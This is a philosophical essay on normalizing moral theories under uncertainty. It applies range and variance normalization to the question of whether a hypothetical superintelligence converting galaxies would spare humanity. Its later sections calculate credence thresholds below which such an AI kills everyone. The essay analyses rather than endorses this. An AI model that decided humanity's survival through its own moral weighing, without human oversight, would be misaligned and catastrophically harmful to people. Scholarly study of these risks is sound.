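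| 1 in 10^40 | about 10 | about 1 | about 10^19 |

Range normalization would assign 10^−19 to the ordinary difference and 1 to the extreme option in every row, because it ignores how common the extreme options are. Under variance normalization, making an extreme option rarer restores the theory's influence over ordinary decisions. The extreme option hardly affects the scale once its share falls below (s/M)², which is 1 in 10^38 here, where s is the standard deviation of everything else. When extreme options are less rare, they distort the scale less than under range normalization, but they can still leave the theory with almost no weight in everyday choices.

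The last column is harder to accept. Suppose the agent splits her credence between this theory and a Bipolar theory that ranks the extreme option among its worst. The Bipolar theory's best and worst options are 2 standard deviations apart, so the extreme option wins if her credence in the first theory is more than 2√q times her credence in the Bipolar one. If q is 1 in 10^10, a credence of about 1 in 50,000 in the first theory is enough. A theory she finds very improbable can therefore decide the one choice where it has enormous stakes, while a theory she is nearly certain of may have no effect on choices that involve its ordinary differences. This is a kind of fanaticism, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offered normalization partly to cure.

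A standard deviation describes how much value varies across options chosen at random, but an optimizer searches for the best option and takes it, however small that option's share of the measure. Two theories can therefore have the same variance and still differ enormously in how much an agent can gain by finding the best option on each.

The rule Armstrong finds most appealing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* equalizes the distance from the average option to the best across theories, since the job of an agent with a single goal is to move the outcome from random to best. Under that rule, every theory's best option would be equally far above its mean, however rare it was. But this rule treated the two mirror-image theories unequally, because it ignores how far options can fall below the mean.

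### Why variance might give theories equal say

The main case for variance normalization rests on two formal arguments by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues about giving theories equal say. In one, they start from a theory on which all options are equally good. Such a theory can't affect any decision, so it has no say. They measure any other theory's say by how far its values are from the first theory's.

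With two options, A and B, each theory can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its value for A on one axis and its value for B on the other. Theories that are indifferent between A and B lie on the diagonal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues plot theories at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1), whose distances from the diagonal are 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. Giving the theories equal say means scaling them until they all lie equally far from the diagonal. With n options there are n axes, but the procedure is the same.

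The Euclidean (straight-line) distance from a theory to the nearest indifferent theory is √n times the theory's standard deviation. Since √n is the same for every theory, theories at equal distances have equal variances. Euclidean distance gives each option an axis of the same length.

Other definitions of distance lead to other normalization methods. The maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest gap on any single axis, yields range normalization. The l1 norm, which adds up the gaps on all the axes, yields normalization by the mean absolute deviation from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right one, but it does treat all directions in the space alike.

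*Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) offers some mathematical support from voting theory. It proves that the "round" metric, which measures distances as on a sphere, is the only Riemannian metric on the space of utilities that respects the space's natural symmetries. But Riemannian metrics build up distances from squares and products, as Pythagoras's theorem does. The maximum and l1 norms do not, so the theorem does not rule them out, and the distance argument leaves at least three methods possible. In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill also found the grid definition intuitive and relied on the other argument to single out variance.

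That argument uses the idea of voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when all ways for the others to vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how much a theory gains when an agent adds a tiny amount of credence in it. Suppose the agent's existing credences give every option a score, and she then adds a small credence p in a theory T on which A is better than B by Δ. This reverses her ranking of A and B only if the existing scores favoured B by less than about p × Δ. If all margins near zero are equally likely, the probability of a reversal is proportional to p × Δ.

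Averaged over all pairs of options, that probability is proportional to the mean absolute difference, so a method that equalizes theories' chances of deciding a choice should equalize the mean absolute difference. But some choices matter more than others. For a utilitarian, getting the right result matters far more when a million lives are at stake than when the harm is a pinprick. Each reversal is worth Δ on theory T and has a probability proportional to pΔ, so the expected gain is proportional to pΔ². The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equalizing this impact-adjusted voting power equalizes the variance. The gaps are measured in units set by the normalization itself, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that variance normalization is the only method that is consistent with its own units in this way.

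Real voting provides another argument for variance normalization. Under range normalization, a voter gains by exaggerating and scoring every option at the top or bottom of the scale. Exaggerating also increases the variance of her scores, which reduces her weight under variance normalization. Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, has reportedly warned that this protection requires voters to agree about how likely the various outcomes are, which they seldom do. He thinks the incentives for strategic voting are particularly bad when they disagree, and that a voting method should ultimately be judged by its results.

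Quinn's warning matters more for elections than for moral uncertainty. As MacAskill points out in defending a different voting rule, a theory is not an agent and cannot misreport its ranking, and a decision-maker who misreported it on the theory's behalf would only deceive herself. But part of the objection still applies, because two agents with the same credences but different measures over options will calculate different variances and may reach opposite decisions.

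### Whether the ignorance assumptions suit an optimizer

The voting-power proof requires several assumptions about the agent's ignorance. She must regard the options as interchangeable before she assigns her credences, so that relabelling them changes no probabilities. Her uncertainty about how other theories will score the options must be smooth and cover practically every combination of scores. The probability that an option is available must not depend on which others are available. Each decision must involve finitely many options, and a technical condition must keep the averages finite.

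Some of these assumptions fit poorly for an agent that searches for extreme options. Extreme options tend to come in groups, since a machine that can convert one galaxy into optimized substrate can probably convert the next. The agent's options also aren't interchangeable, because it found many of them by looking for whatever scores highest on the theories it already takes seriously.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can reply that they never meant these assumptions as predictions. Measures of voting power similarly assume that voters toss coins, which nobody believes, to show how much influence a voting system gives each person before anything is known about the others. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it limits what the theorem implies. Theories with equal influence on average over every imaginable set of rival theories may have very unequal influence over what a particular superintelligence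 does with its actual credences.

Rare extremes cause a separate problem. The proof takes the added credence p towards zero, where the probability of reversing a ranking is proportional to p × Δ. This proportionality fails once p × Δ is as large as the usual gaps between scores. For an option 10^5 standard deviations above the mean, that happens at a credence of about 1 in 100,000. Above that credence, the theory almost always determines how the option ranks, so raising the agent's credence from 1% to 50% changes very little. The theorem therefore equalizes the effect only of credences far smaller than those of any agent who takes a theory seriously.

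### Ink colours and other duplicates

The official chose *a* over *b* when she had three agreements to choose from. Suppose she can sign *c* in any of several ink colours and lists each colour as a separate option. Ink colour has no importance under either theory.

| Options counted | Standard deviation, theory 1 | Standard deviation, theory 2 | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
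| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.471 | 0.408 | 1.167 | 1.102 | *a* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* in two colours | 0.433 | 0.354 | 1.270 | 1.273 | *b* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* in ten colours | 0.276 | 0.204 | 1.990 | 2.205 | *b* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* in ten colours that share one third of the weight | 0.471 | 0.408 | 1.167 | 1.102 | *a* |

A second ink colour narrowly reverses the decision, and with ten colours the margin is clear. Every copy of *c* has a value of ½ on theory 2, exactly the mean, so each copy increases the number of options without adding to the sum of squared deviations. On theory 1 the copies lie slightly below the mean and add a little to that sum. Theory 2's standard deviation therefore falls faster, and theory 2 gains weight. Geometrically, each copy adds another axis along which theories can differ from indifference.

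Range normalization gives *a* 0.55 and *b* 0.45 in every row. It is the only one of the five methods Armstrong compared that such duplicates do not affect.

The natural remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to split the one-third share that *c* had before among its ten versions, so that nothing changes. MacAskill adopted this solution, at Cotton-Barratt's suggestion, for a similar problem with the Borda rule, which scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, weighted by credence in each theory. In his example, a runaway train is heading towards five people, and Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts it towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. Her credences are 40% in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two forms of Kantianism.

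Flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40. If the agent can flick it left or right and counts these as two options, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50. Giving each direction half the weight that flicking had as a single option restores the original verdict.

Splitting the weight works only if the agent knows each option's original size. MacAskill relies on an intuitive sense of size, on which "Tim picks up a cup" covers more possibilities than "Tim picks up a whisky-filled cup at 2am on Christmas Day". He lists several ways to make this precise. The measure could be uniform over all possible positions and velocities of particles, or give more weight to possibilities with short descriptions. It could follow the principle of maximum entropy, which generalizes the rule of treating possibilities equally when there is no reason to favour any of them. Or it could be the agent's fundamental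 prior, the probabilities she would assign without any evidence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose this last measure.

These measures could assign very different shares to extreme options. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a galaxy's particles would be optimized for anything, so a uniform measure over arrangements gives optimized ones an almost infinitesimal share. But "fill the galaxy with copies of the happiest possible mind" is a short description, so a measure that favours simplicity could give that option a much larger share. Because the standard deviation depends on M√q, the choice between these measures could change a theory's weight by many orders of magnitude.

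Armstrong raises another worry about irrelevant details. He treats an option as a complete policy, which specifies what the agent will do in each situation it might face. Suppose an agent will choose between acts worth 0 and 1 on some theory. With equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.5. If the agent will first learn whether a distant star's light is slightly redder or bluer than expected, with equal probability, there are four policies, since the agent may act differently in the two cases. Their expected values are 0, ½, ½ and 1, so the standard deviation falls to 0.354. With 100 equally likely shades, it would be 0.05.

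If the star's colour split up every decision the agent might face, it would shrink every theory's standard deviation by the same proportion, and the theories' relative weights would not change. But if it splits up only some decisions, theories whose stakes lie mainly in those decisions gain weight for no good reason. Armstrong calls this "a big worry" because it stops an agent from ignoring irrelevant variables. Range normalization does not have this problem, and neither do the two methods that measure from the mean to the best or the worst option.

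The broad version of variance normalization seems to avoid this objection because it averages the variances of separate decisions instead of taking the variance of whole policies. The variance is 0.25 whether the star is redder or bluer, so the average is still 0.25. Duplicates within a decision, like the ink colours, can still affect the broad version unless the agent divides up their weight.

One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that normalizing by some form of variance would be best, because an agent can estimate it from a sample of options without listing all of them. This works well for ordinary options but badly for rare extremes. If one option in 10^10 is extreme, a sample of a million has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. Almost every agent sampling this way would set its scale as if extreme options did not exist, and the few that sampled one would conclude that ordinary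 differences hardly matter.

Another commenter suggested replacing a uniform measure with the distribution produced by picking a theory at random and taking the policy it ranks highest. An extreme option that some theory ranks first would then no longer be rare. With two theories at even odds, it would have half the weight, and on its own theory it would be only one standard deviation above the mean. Extra copies of *c* would have no effect, since neither theory ranks *c* first. However, the scale would depend on the agent's credences, so changing them would also change how much each theory's values count.

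### Theories without a finite range or variance

Many theories set no limit on how good or bad an option can be. Range normalization then divides by an infinite range, which shrinks every finite difference on the theory to zero, so the theory has no influence over any ordinary choice. If two theories are both unlimited, the ratio of their ranges is undefined.

According to MacAskill, one advantage of variance normalization is that it can handle many unlimited theories. Suppose that half the options by weight have a value of 1, a quarter have a value of 2, an eighth have a value of 3, and so on without end. The range is infinite, but the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √2, so the agent can compare this theory with others as usual.

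This depends on the large values becoming rare quickly enough. Suppose instead that the options have values of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with weights of 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. The mean is 4, but the variance is infinite, because each squared value is four times the previous one and its weight is only a third as large. Statisticians call such distributions fat-tailed. In general, if the share of options worth more than x falls in proportion to x^−α, the variance is finite only if α is greater than 2, and here α is about 1.58.

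In a finite universe, such a list would end somewhere, so the variance would be finite, but its size would depend heavily on where the list ended. The standard deviation is about 11 with only the first 10 options, about 50 with 20 and about 890 with 40. Options 21 to 40 together have less than one three-billionth of the weight, but including them makes the scale factor about 18 times larger. An agent that kept discovering larger options would have to keep reducing this theory's weight in every other decision.

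### How far the measure decides the verdict

In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill reject range normalization because of the cosmology objection and call variance normalization more plausible. Their version uses a fixed prior over outcomes and makes the gap between the average outcome and one a standard deviation better equal on every view. The prior has to stay fixed because, if news of a universe a billion times larger shifted probability onto outcomes a billion times greater, the standard deviation of a linear theory would also rise a billionfold, and the objection would return.

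Under this method, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the view without limits than on the other two, so that view has more influence over choices between good futures. The cautious option wins easily when the gap is the same size on all three views, but here it wins only narrowly. Both options look attractive compared with extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill used assumed numbers and do not draw strong conclusions.

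Their caution is justified, because the result can change completely with the measure. The calculation below gives their three views equal credence and uses the values they assigned to four futures, but the weights are invented. Extinction has 30% of the weight, eutopia and dystopia (the best and worst futures, as before) have the weights in the table, and the common-sense utopia has the rest. Scores are relative to extinction, which is at 0.

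| Weight of the best future | Weight of the worst future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.4 | −12.8 |

The ambitious option is much better than the cautious one in the first row and much worse than extinction in the second. The only difference is that in the second row the agent regards the worst future as a hundred times rarer. The reversal follows from the formula for rare extremes. On the view that limits value only from above, the worst future is worth −10,000 and accounts for nearly all of the variance. Making it a hundred times rarer cuts that view's standard deviation from 100 to 10, so after normalization the ambitious option's 10% risk of dystopia counts ten times as heavily against it on that view. The standard deviation of the view without limits falls only from 0.014 to 0.010,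 because the best future still contributes most of it.

So an agent who thinks dystopia is rarer becomes less willing to risk it, even though the risk is 10% in both cases. That is a strange way for a measure to affect a decision. A defender could say that rarer horrors are more exceptional by that view's own standards, but it is hard to see why this should make the same chance of one more serious.

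Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a way to resist their conclusion that views without limits should have the most influence over choices between good futures. Someone who did not yet know what the universe was like would expect such views to have their greatest stakes in universes where far more value was achievable than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. On that approach, the views should have their influence in those universes and very little in this one. A fixed prior is open to this reply because, to be unaffected by astronomical news, it must already give some weight to much larger universes. The standard deviation of a linear theory then includes whatever an agent could achieve in them, so even universes with a tiny share of the weight can determine how much the theory counts here.

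## Whether vast options weaken the case for sparing humanity

A vast option set can strengthen or weaken the case for sparing humanity, depending on whether it widens the spread of value more under the utilitarian theory U or the protective theory H. Suppose a superintelligence can convert every galaxy it can reach into optimized substrate, or convert all of them except the Milky Way, which it leaves to humanity. According to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. Because U is linear, sparing one galaxy gives up about 5 × 10^−11 of the value of full conversion.

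If the worst option on U is an empty universe, at 0, and the best is full conversion, at 1, then the range of U is 1. Adding a universe full of optimized suffering would double the range and halve the normalized loss from sparing humanity, which changes little in what follows. How happy the humans in the preserve are also matters little, since the loss on U can't exceed one galaxy's worth of value. Delay could matter more. If looking after humans slowed the AI's expansion and a thousand other galaxies slipped out of reach, the loss from sparing them would be about a thousand times as large.

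Write c for the cost of sparing on U and g for the gain on H, both after normalization, and p for the AI's credence in H, with the rest of its credence in U. Sparing humanity has the higher score when p × g > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

p > c / (c + g)

The right-hand side is the sparing threshold, the lowest credence in H at which the AI leaves humanity alive. The threshold is one half if the cost and the gain are equal, and about one in a billion if the gain is a billion times the cost.

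The thresholds below are illustrative. They come from simplified theories and assume that normalization is an acceptable way to compare U with H. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) warns that the judgments of utilitarianism and deontology (theories based on duties and prohibitions) may be fundamentally incomparable. If they are, a threshold shows only what a normalization rule recommends.

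### Range normalization and the shape of the protective theory

| What H values | Gain from sparing, as a share of H's range | Sparing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The survival of existing people and little else | about 1 | 5 × 10^−11 |
| Human futures, with a good one at 0.8 and the worst at −10,000 | 8 × 10^−5 | 6 × 10^−7 |
| Avoiding killings, which add up, with 10^30 possible victims | 8 × 10^−21 | almost 1 |
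| Human flourishing, in proportion to resources | 5 × 10^−11 | one half |

Suppose H is satiable and its best and worst options differ almost entirely in whether existing humans survive. Sparing them then gains nearly the whole range, and the threshold probability for H is 5 × 10^−11. An AI that gave H a one in 10 billion chance of being true should still leave humanity the Milky Way.

Here the vast option set strengthens the case for sparing humanity. An AI that could reach only ten galaxies would give up a tenth of U's range by sparing one, and its threshold for doing so would be about 9%. Each additional galaxy it can reach makes the Milky Way a smaller part of what matters on U, while the number of people whose survival matters on H stays the same.

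The second row covers a very bad worst case, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's values for the view that limits value only from above. If H assigns these values to human futures, and the preserve would contain a common-sense utopia, the range is 10,001 and the gain is 0.8 / 10,001, or 8 × 10^−5. The possibility of a dystopia reduces the stakes of survival ten-thousandfold, but the threshold is still under one in a million.

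However, −10,000 is a placeholder for a very bad outcome, and the real figure could be far lower. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that value might plausibly have a ceiling but no floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If a common-sense utopia around a single star comes close to the ceiling, and about 10^22 star systems are accessible, then the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. With −10^22 in place of −10,000, the gain on H falls to 8 × 10^−23 and the threshold is almost 1.

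The threshold passes one half when the worst future is about 16 billion times as bad as the best is good. H therefore no longer gives an AI enough reason to spare humanity if it is easy to satisfy but its worst future is bad enough. An AI that scales H by its range would then let humanity die because of terrible futures it has no intention of creating. Scaling every theory by the gap between extinction and the best future would avoid this problem. The gain would be 0.8 however bad the worst future was, and the threshold would be 6 × 10^−11.

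Suppose that, according to H, all killings are equally wrong and the wrongs add up. If the AI could create 10^30 people and kill them all, the deaths of today's eight billion people would make up 8 × 10^−21 of H's range. The AI would then spare humanity only if its credence in U were below about 1.6 × 10^−10. With N possible victims, it would spare humanity only if its credence in H were above N / (N + 1.6 × 10^20).

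| People the AI could kill | Sparing threshold |
|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 (everyone now alive) | 5 × 10^−11 |
| 10^18 | 0.6% |
| 10^20 | 38% |
| 10^22 | 98% |

A toll of 10^30 victims is modest for this subject. Häggström uses a figure of 10^45 beings for a single galaxy of hedonium.

Part of the trouble is that a galaxy is an extravagant gift to eight billion people. If the AI spared only the solar system, one star system in 10^22, the cost on U would be 10^−22 and the threshold about 1.2%, even with 10^30 possible victims. But a smaller preserve helps only while the number of victims stays well below what the AI could manage. Let k be the resources that keep one existing human alive, v the resources needed to create and kill one person, and R everything the AI controls. Sparing n people costs nk/R of the range on U. The worst option on H is to spend everything on victims, of whom there would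 be R/v, so sparing n people gains nv/R. The threshold is therefore

k / (k + v)

and R has dropped out. The size of the universe no longer matters, because both stakes shrink together. If keeping a biological human alive takes a million times the resources needed to create and kill a digital person, the threshold is 0.999999. If the humans agreed to live as efficient software, k might fall to about v and the threshold to one half.

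A theory would be more protective if each further death added less to the wrong than the one before. If the wrong grew with the logarithm of the number killed, eight billion deaths would be a third as bad as 10^30 deaths, and the threshold for sparing the Milky Way would be 1.5 × 10^−10. If it grew with the square root, the threshold would be about 36%. The protection disappears only if the wrong grows nearly in proportion to the number killed.

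Suppose both theories are linear, with value on H proportional to the resources that support flourishing humans. The best option on H is then to fill all 20 billion galaxies with them. If humans fill the Milky Way preserve, the gain on H is 5 × 10^−11 of its range and the loss on U is the same fraction of its range, so the threshold is one half.

The same comparison applies to the next galaxy, and the one after that. If x is the share of the universe that goes to humans, the score is

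p × x + (1 − p) × (1 − x)

As x increases, this score rises steadily if p is above one half and falls steadily if p is below it, so the highest score is at one end. At 51% credence in H, humans receive every galaxy, and at 49% they receive none. A small preserve is possible only at exactly 50%, when every division of the universe scores the same.

Having more linear theories makes this worse for humanity. Suppose the AI considers ten of them, each with a different best way to fill the universe. It has 11% credence in one and about 9.9% in each of the others, including the one that values human flourishing. The AI then uses every galaxy according to the first theory, although it thinks that theory is 89% likely to be false.

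A compromise use of resources could solve this problem. If some kind of mind had 60% of the maximum value on both U and H, filling the universe with it would score 0.6, which beats either extreme as long as p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt that such compromises exist. They expect value per unit of resources to be fat-tailed, so that on a linear view almost every use falls far short of the single best one. Forethought's later paper, however, takes no firm position on whether the best uses are over a thousand times better than nearly all others. One of its reasons is a thought experiment that offers a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. The paper suggests that, intuitively, the guarantee is either better or at least not clearly worse.

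Between the satiable and linear cases, a medium-sized preserve can score highest. If value on H grows with the square root of the human share x, and p is the credence in H, the score is p√x + (1 − p)(1 − x), which is highest when x = (p / 2(1 − p))². At 1% credence in H, humans should receive about 0.0026% of the universe, or roughly 510,000 galaxies, which is far more than Bostrom proposed.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* offers a compromise of this size. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to "super-beneficiaries" (digital minds that gain far more well-being per unit of resources), and giving humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. They estimate that the third is 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian and may be over 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective. With a loss of 10^−4 and a gain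 of 0.9, the threshold is about 1 in 9,000. They base the 90% figure on the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible, which presupposes that ordinary human concerns are satiable. If value from the human perspective were linear in resources, 0.01% of the resources would be worth only 0.01% of the maximum, and the threshold would return to one half.

### Variance normalization and the rarity of survival

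Under variance normalization, the thresholds also depend on how common different kinds of options are. Suppose that on H every option in which humans survive is worth 1, every other option is worth 0, and the two groups have equal total weight. The standard deviation is then one half, so survival is worth 2 standard deviations.

Suppose that on U, a share q of the options are worth about 1, because they fill the universe with optimized substrate, and the rest are worth almost nothing. The standard deviation is then about √q, so sparing the Milky Way loses 5 × 10^−11 / √q standard deviations of value. If q is 10^−12, the loss is 5 × 10^−5 standard deviations and the threshold is about 2.5 × 10^−5. If q is 10^−30, the loss is 50,000 standard deviations and the threshold is about 0.99996. The threshold is one half when q is about 6 × 10^−22.

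Those results assume that human survival is common among the options and optimization is extremely rare. Survival may be rare too, since most things a superintelligence could do with the solar system would kill everyone in it. If humans survive in only a small share r of the options, the standard deviation on H is about √r, so survival is worth about 1/√r standard deviations.

| Share of options that optimize the universe (q) | Share in which humans survive (r) | Cost on U | Gain on H | Sparing threshold |
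|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | one half | 5 × 10^−5 | 2 | 2.5 × 10^−5 |
| 10^−30 | one half | 50,000 | 2 | 0.99996 |
| 10^−30 | 10^−10 | 50,000 | 10^5 | one third |
| 10^−30 | 10^−20 | 50,000 | 10^10 | 5 × 10^−6 |
| 10^−30 | 10^−30 | 50,000 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^−11 |

When survival and optimization are both rare, the threshold stays below one half as long as survival is less than about 4 × 10^20 times as common as optimization. When they are equally rare, the threshold is the same as under range normalization with a satiable H.

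It is unclear whether that condition holds. Keeping people alive restricts what happens on and around one planet, whereas optimizing the universe restricts nearly every particle in 20 billion galaxies. A uniform measure over arrangements of matter would therefore make optimization rarer than keeping people alive by far more than a factor of 4 × 10^20, and humanity would die unless the AI were practically certain of H. A measure that favours short descriptions could make the two much closer in rarity, because both can be described in a few words.

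Less extreme options also affect the threshold. Suppose the remaining options differ by about two galaxies' worth of optimized substrate, which is a standard deviation of 10^−10 on U. That is far larger than the 10^−15 contributed by the fully optimized options when q is 10^−30. Sparing the Milky Way then lowers U by half a standard deviation, and if humans survive in half the options, the threshold falls from 99.996% to 20%. Under this method, an AI with many modestly ambitious options is safer for humanity than one whose options are all useless except for a few perfect ones.

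Variance normalization also faces a difficulty that Forethought raises about theories with extreme upsides. Someone who takes seriously a view on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses should also give some credence to views on which it is a hundred thousand times better, then ten billion times better. It seems unreasonable to cut credence a hundredfold at each step. But if credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the most extreme views always dominate, and the expected value of the best use has no finite limit. Forethought takes this as a sign that such methods give too much weight to views with extreme upsides.

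The difficulty can undo the protection in the first row of the table. Suppose the AI has 1% credence in H, so that sparing humanity is worth 0.02 after weighting. It has 50% credence in U, and it also considers variants of U that value ever more specific substrates. Each variant's substrate is 10,000 times rarer among the options than the previous one's, which makes a galaxy of it worth a hundred times as many standard deviations, but the AI's credence falls by only a factor of ten. At the third variant, its credence is 0.05% and the Milky Way is worth 50 standard deviations. The loss from sparing humanity is then 0.0005 × 50 = 0.025, which exceeds 0.02, so the AI converts the Milky Way into a substrate that it thinks is almost certainly not the best one.

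### The shapes of real moral theories

Under both methods, only the ratio of the two scale factors matters, as in the earlier choice between *a* and *b*. A superintelligence's enormous options therefore don't by themselves weaken the case for sparing humanity. Human survival might shrink to a trillionth of H's scale, but the AI should still spare humanity if the Milky Way has shrunk to a smaller fraction of U's scale. The case does weaken when the AI has options that stretch H's scale more than U's, such as creating vast numbers of new victims or hells that can get worse without limit.

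Only some theories of rights have the protective shape. If a theory forbids killing one innocent person as strongly as it forbids killing many, survival spans the whole range and the threshold is tiny. If rights violations add up, the theory belongs with the additive cases above.

Rights also bear on the size of the preserve. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that deontological theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as impermissible. People have a claim to their bodies, their homes and perhaps their planet, but nobody has a comparable claim to a star on the far side of the galaxy. On such a theory, leaving the solar system alone secures most of the value of sparing humanity and lowers U by 10^−22. Sparing the rest of the Milky Way as well would lower U by half a trillion times as much and might add little or no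 value.

Contractualism, best known from T. M. Scanlon's work, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. It usually compares their objections one by one instead of adding them up, so an AI that killed 10^30 people would face no stronger objection than one that killed a single person. Adding victims therefore doesn't widen the range, but the range can still grow if the AI could do worse things to one person than kill them. Suppose death costs someone 40 years of life, and the AI could instead torture one person for a billion years, with each year of torture as bad as losing a year of life. Sparing humanity is then worth 4 × 10^−8 of the range, and the threshold is about 1 in 800.

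Contractarian theories, which base moral claims on terms self-interested parties would agree to, offer much less. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some of these theories would entitle humans to a large share of resources if humans held great power over digital minds. By the same reasoning, humans with no power over a superintelligence would be entitled to very little.

Person-affecting views, which follow the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", seem more promising. On the strict version, only existing people count, so the AI cannot enlarge the range by creating more people, but it can still do so by lengthening lives. If the AI could keep people happy for 10 billion years but would leave them only another 40 in the preserve, survival would be worth 4 × 10^−9 of the range and the threshold would be about 1.2%. A preserve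 whose inhabitants could also live that long would recover most of the gain.

The strict version has few defenders because it implies, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version, which gives extra weight to existing people but also values new ones, is easier to believe, but it gives an AI almost no reason to spare humanity. If the Milky Way could hold 10^45 happy digital minds, each of the eight billion existing people would have to count about 10^35 times as much as a digital mind to outweigh them. With any smaller weight, the weaker version favours conversion.

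Even the strict version protects humanity only if the AI decides early enough. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the complications arising from person-affecting principles disappear once super-beneficiaries exist. If the AI converts distant galaxies before deciding what to do about Earth, 10^45 digital minds might already exist in a single galaxy, and all of them would count as existing people whom the AI could kill. Human survival would then make up 8 × 10^−36 of the range, and the threshold would be almost 1. An AI that decided before creating anyone would spare humanity at a credence of 5 × 10^−11.

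Common-sense morality seems satiable, at least about good futures. Forethought suggests that, intuitively, we should not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, however good that future is. Anyone who agrees must think the utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best future. On that view, the threshold is 5 × 10^−8 or lower if the options include no terrible futures.

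### Doubts about satiable theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if, on that view, a wide range of futures come close to the best, and "fussy" if very few do. They argue that most satiable theories, though natural candidates for easygoing views, are fussy, and that the rest are implausible.

The argument starts with the size of the universe. The most natural way to limit value is to cap the value of the universe as a whole. But the universe probably contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, so anything that humans or their AIs do changes its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is nearly straight, so the theory behaves as if it were linear. If H had a cap of this kind, its threshold would be about one half instead of 5 × 10^−11.

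The alternative is to put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. This avoids the problem of aliens but violates stochastic dominance, a basic principle of choice. On such a view, one option can be better than a second that is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be true.

These doubts probably do not defeat the hedging argument, for two reasons. First, the argument needs very little credence in satiable theories. A credence of one in a million would still be 20,000 times the threshold in the first row of the opening table. Second, the doubts concern theories about how good the future is as a whole. A duty not to kill the people who now exist could have a limited range because there are only so many of them, and distant aliens would not make it linear.

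A more serious problem with relying on satiable theories is that a low ceiling protects humans only if the theory assigns value to humans in particular. If the ceiling applies to happiness of any kind, then once the AI has filled 20 billion galaxies with hedonium, value is as close to the ceiling as it can get, and saving eight billion people adds practically nothing. Of the three views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the two with ceilings would give the AI no reason to keep humans if digital happiness counted as much as human happiness. Satiability reduces how much value the AI gives up by protecting humans, but the reason to protect them has to come from special concern for existing people or for human ways of life.

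The result also depends on how finely the AI divides its credence among protective theories. Suppose it has 5% credence in a satiable version of H and 5% in an additive version with 10^30 possible victims. If the two are normalized separately, the satiable version alone contributes a gain of 0.05, against a loss on U of about 5 × 10^−11, so humanity survives. But *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests, following MacAskill's earlier work, that an agent should merge all the theories it can compare into a single "virtual" theory before dealing with the incomparable ones.

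If the two versions of H agree about how bad it is to kill the people now alive, they are comparable, and the AI should merge them. The merged theory's range comes almost entirely from the additive version and is about 6 × 10^19 times as large as the value of sparing humanity, so the weighted gain falls from 0.05 to about 1.6 × 10^−21. The AI now kills everyone, though its credences haven't changed. A theory that agrees with H about the wrongness of killing can therefore remove the protection that H provided on its own.

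### Theories that favour human extinction

Moral hedging requires the AI to consider every theory in which it has credence, and on some theories human extinction would be an improvement. Let E be a theory of this kind, and let g_E be the share of its scale that the AI gives up by sparing humanity. With several theories in play, the AI should spare humanity when

p_H × g_H > p_U × c + p_E × g_E

Suppose that on E the presence of humans is nearly all that matters, as their survival is on the satiable version of H. If the AI has 1% credence in E, it needs slightly more than 1% credence in H to spare humanity, compared with 5 × 10^−11 without E. If its credences in H and E are equal, their effects cancel, and the AI does not spare humanity, because doing so loses one galaxy on U.

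Most arguments for extinction do not lead to a theory of that shape. Häggström describes a possible version of hedonistic utilitarianism on which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. He finds this less absurd than it sounds, because evolution might have given us badly mistaken views about our own happiness. An AI that accepted the theory would try to exterminate all sentient life. But the theory is linear, and its worst option is a universe full of suffering minds. If 10^24 people lived in the Milky Way and the AI could create 2 × 10^55 minds just as miserable, the difference between sparing humanity and exterminating it would be about 5 × 10^−32 of the theory's range. Range normalization would therefore give the theory almost no influence on the choice, however confident the AI is in it.

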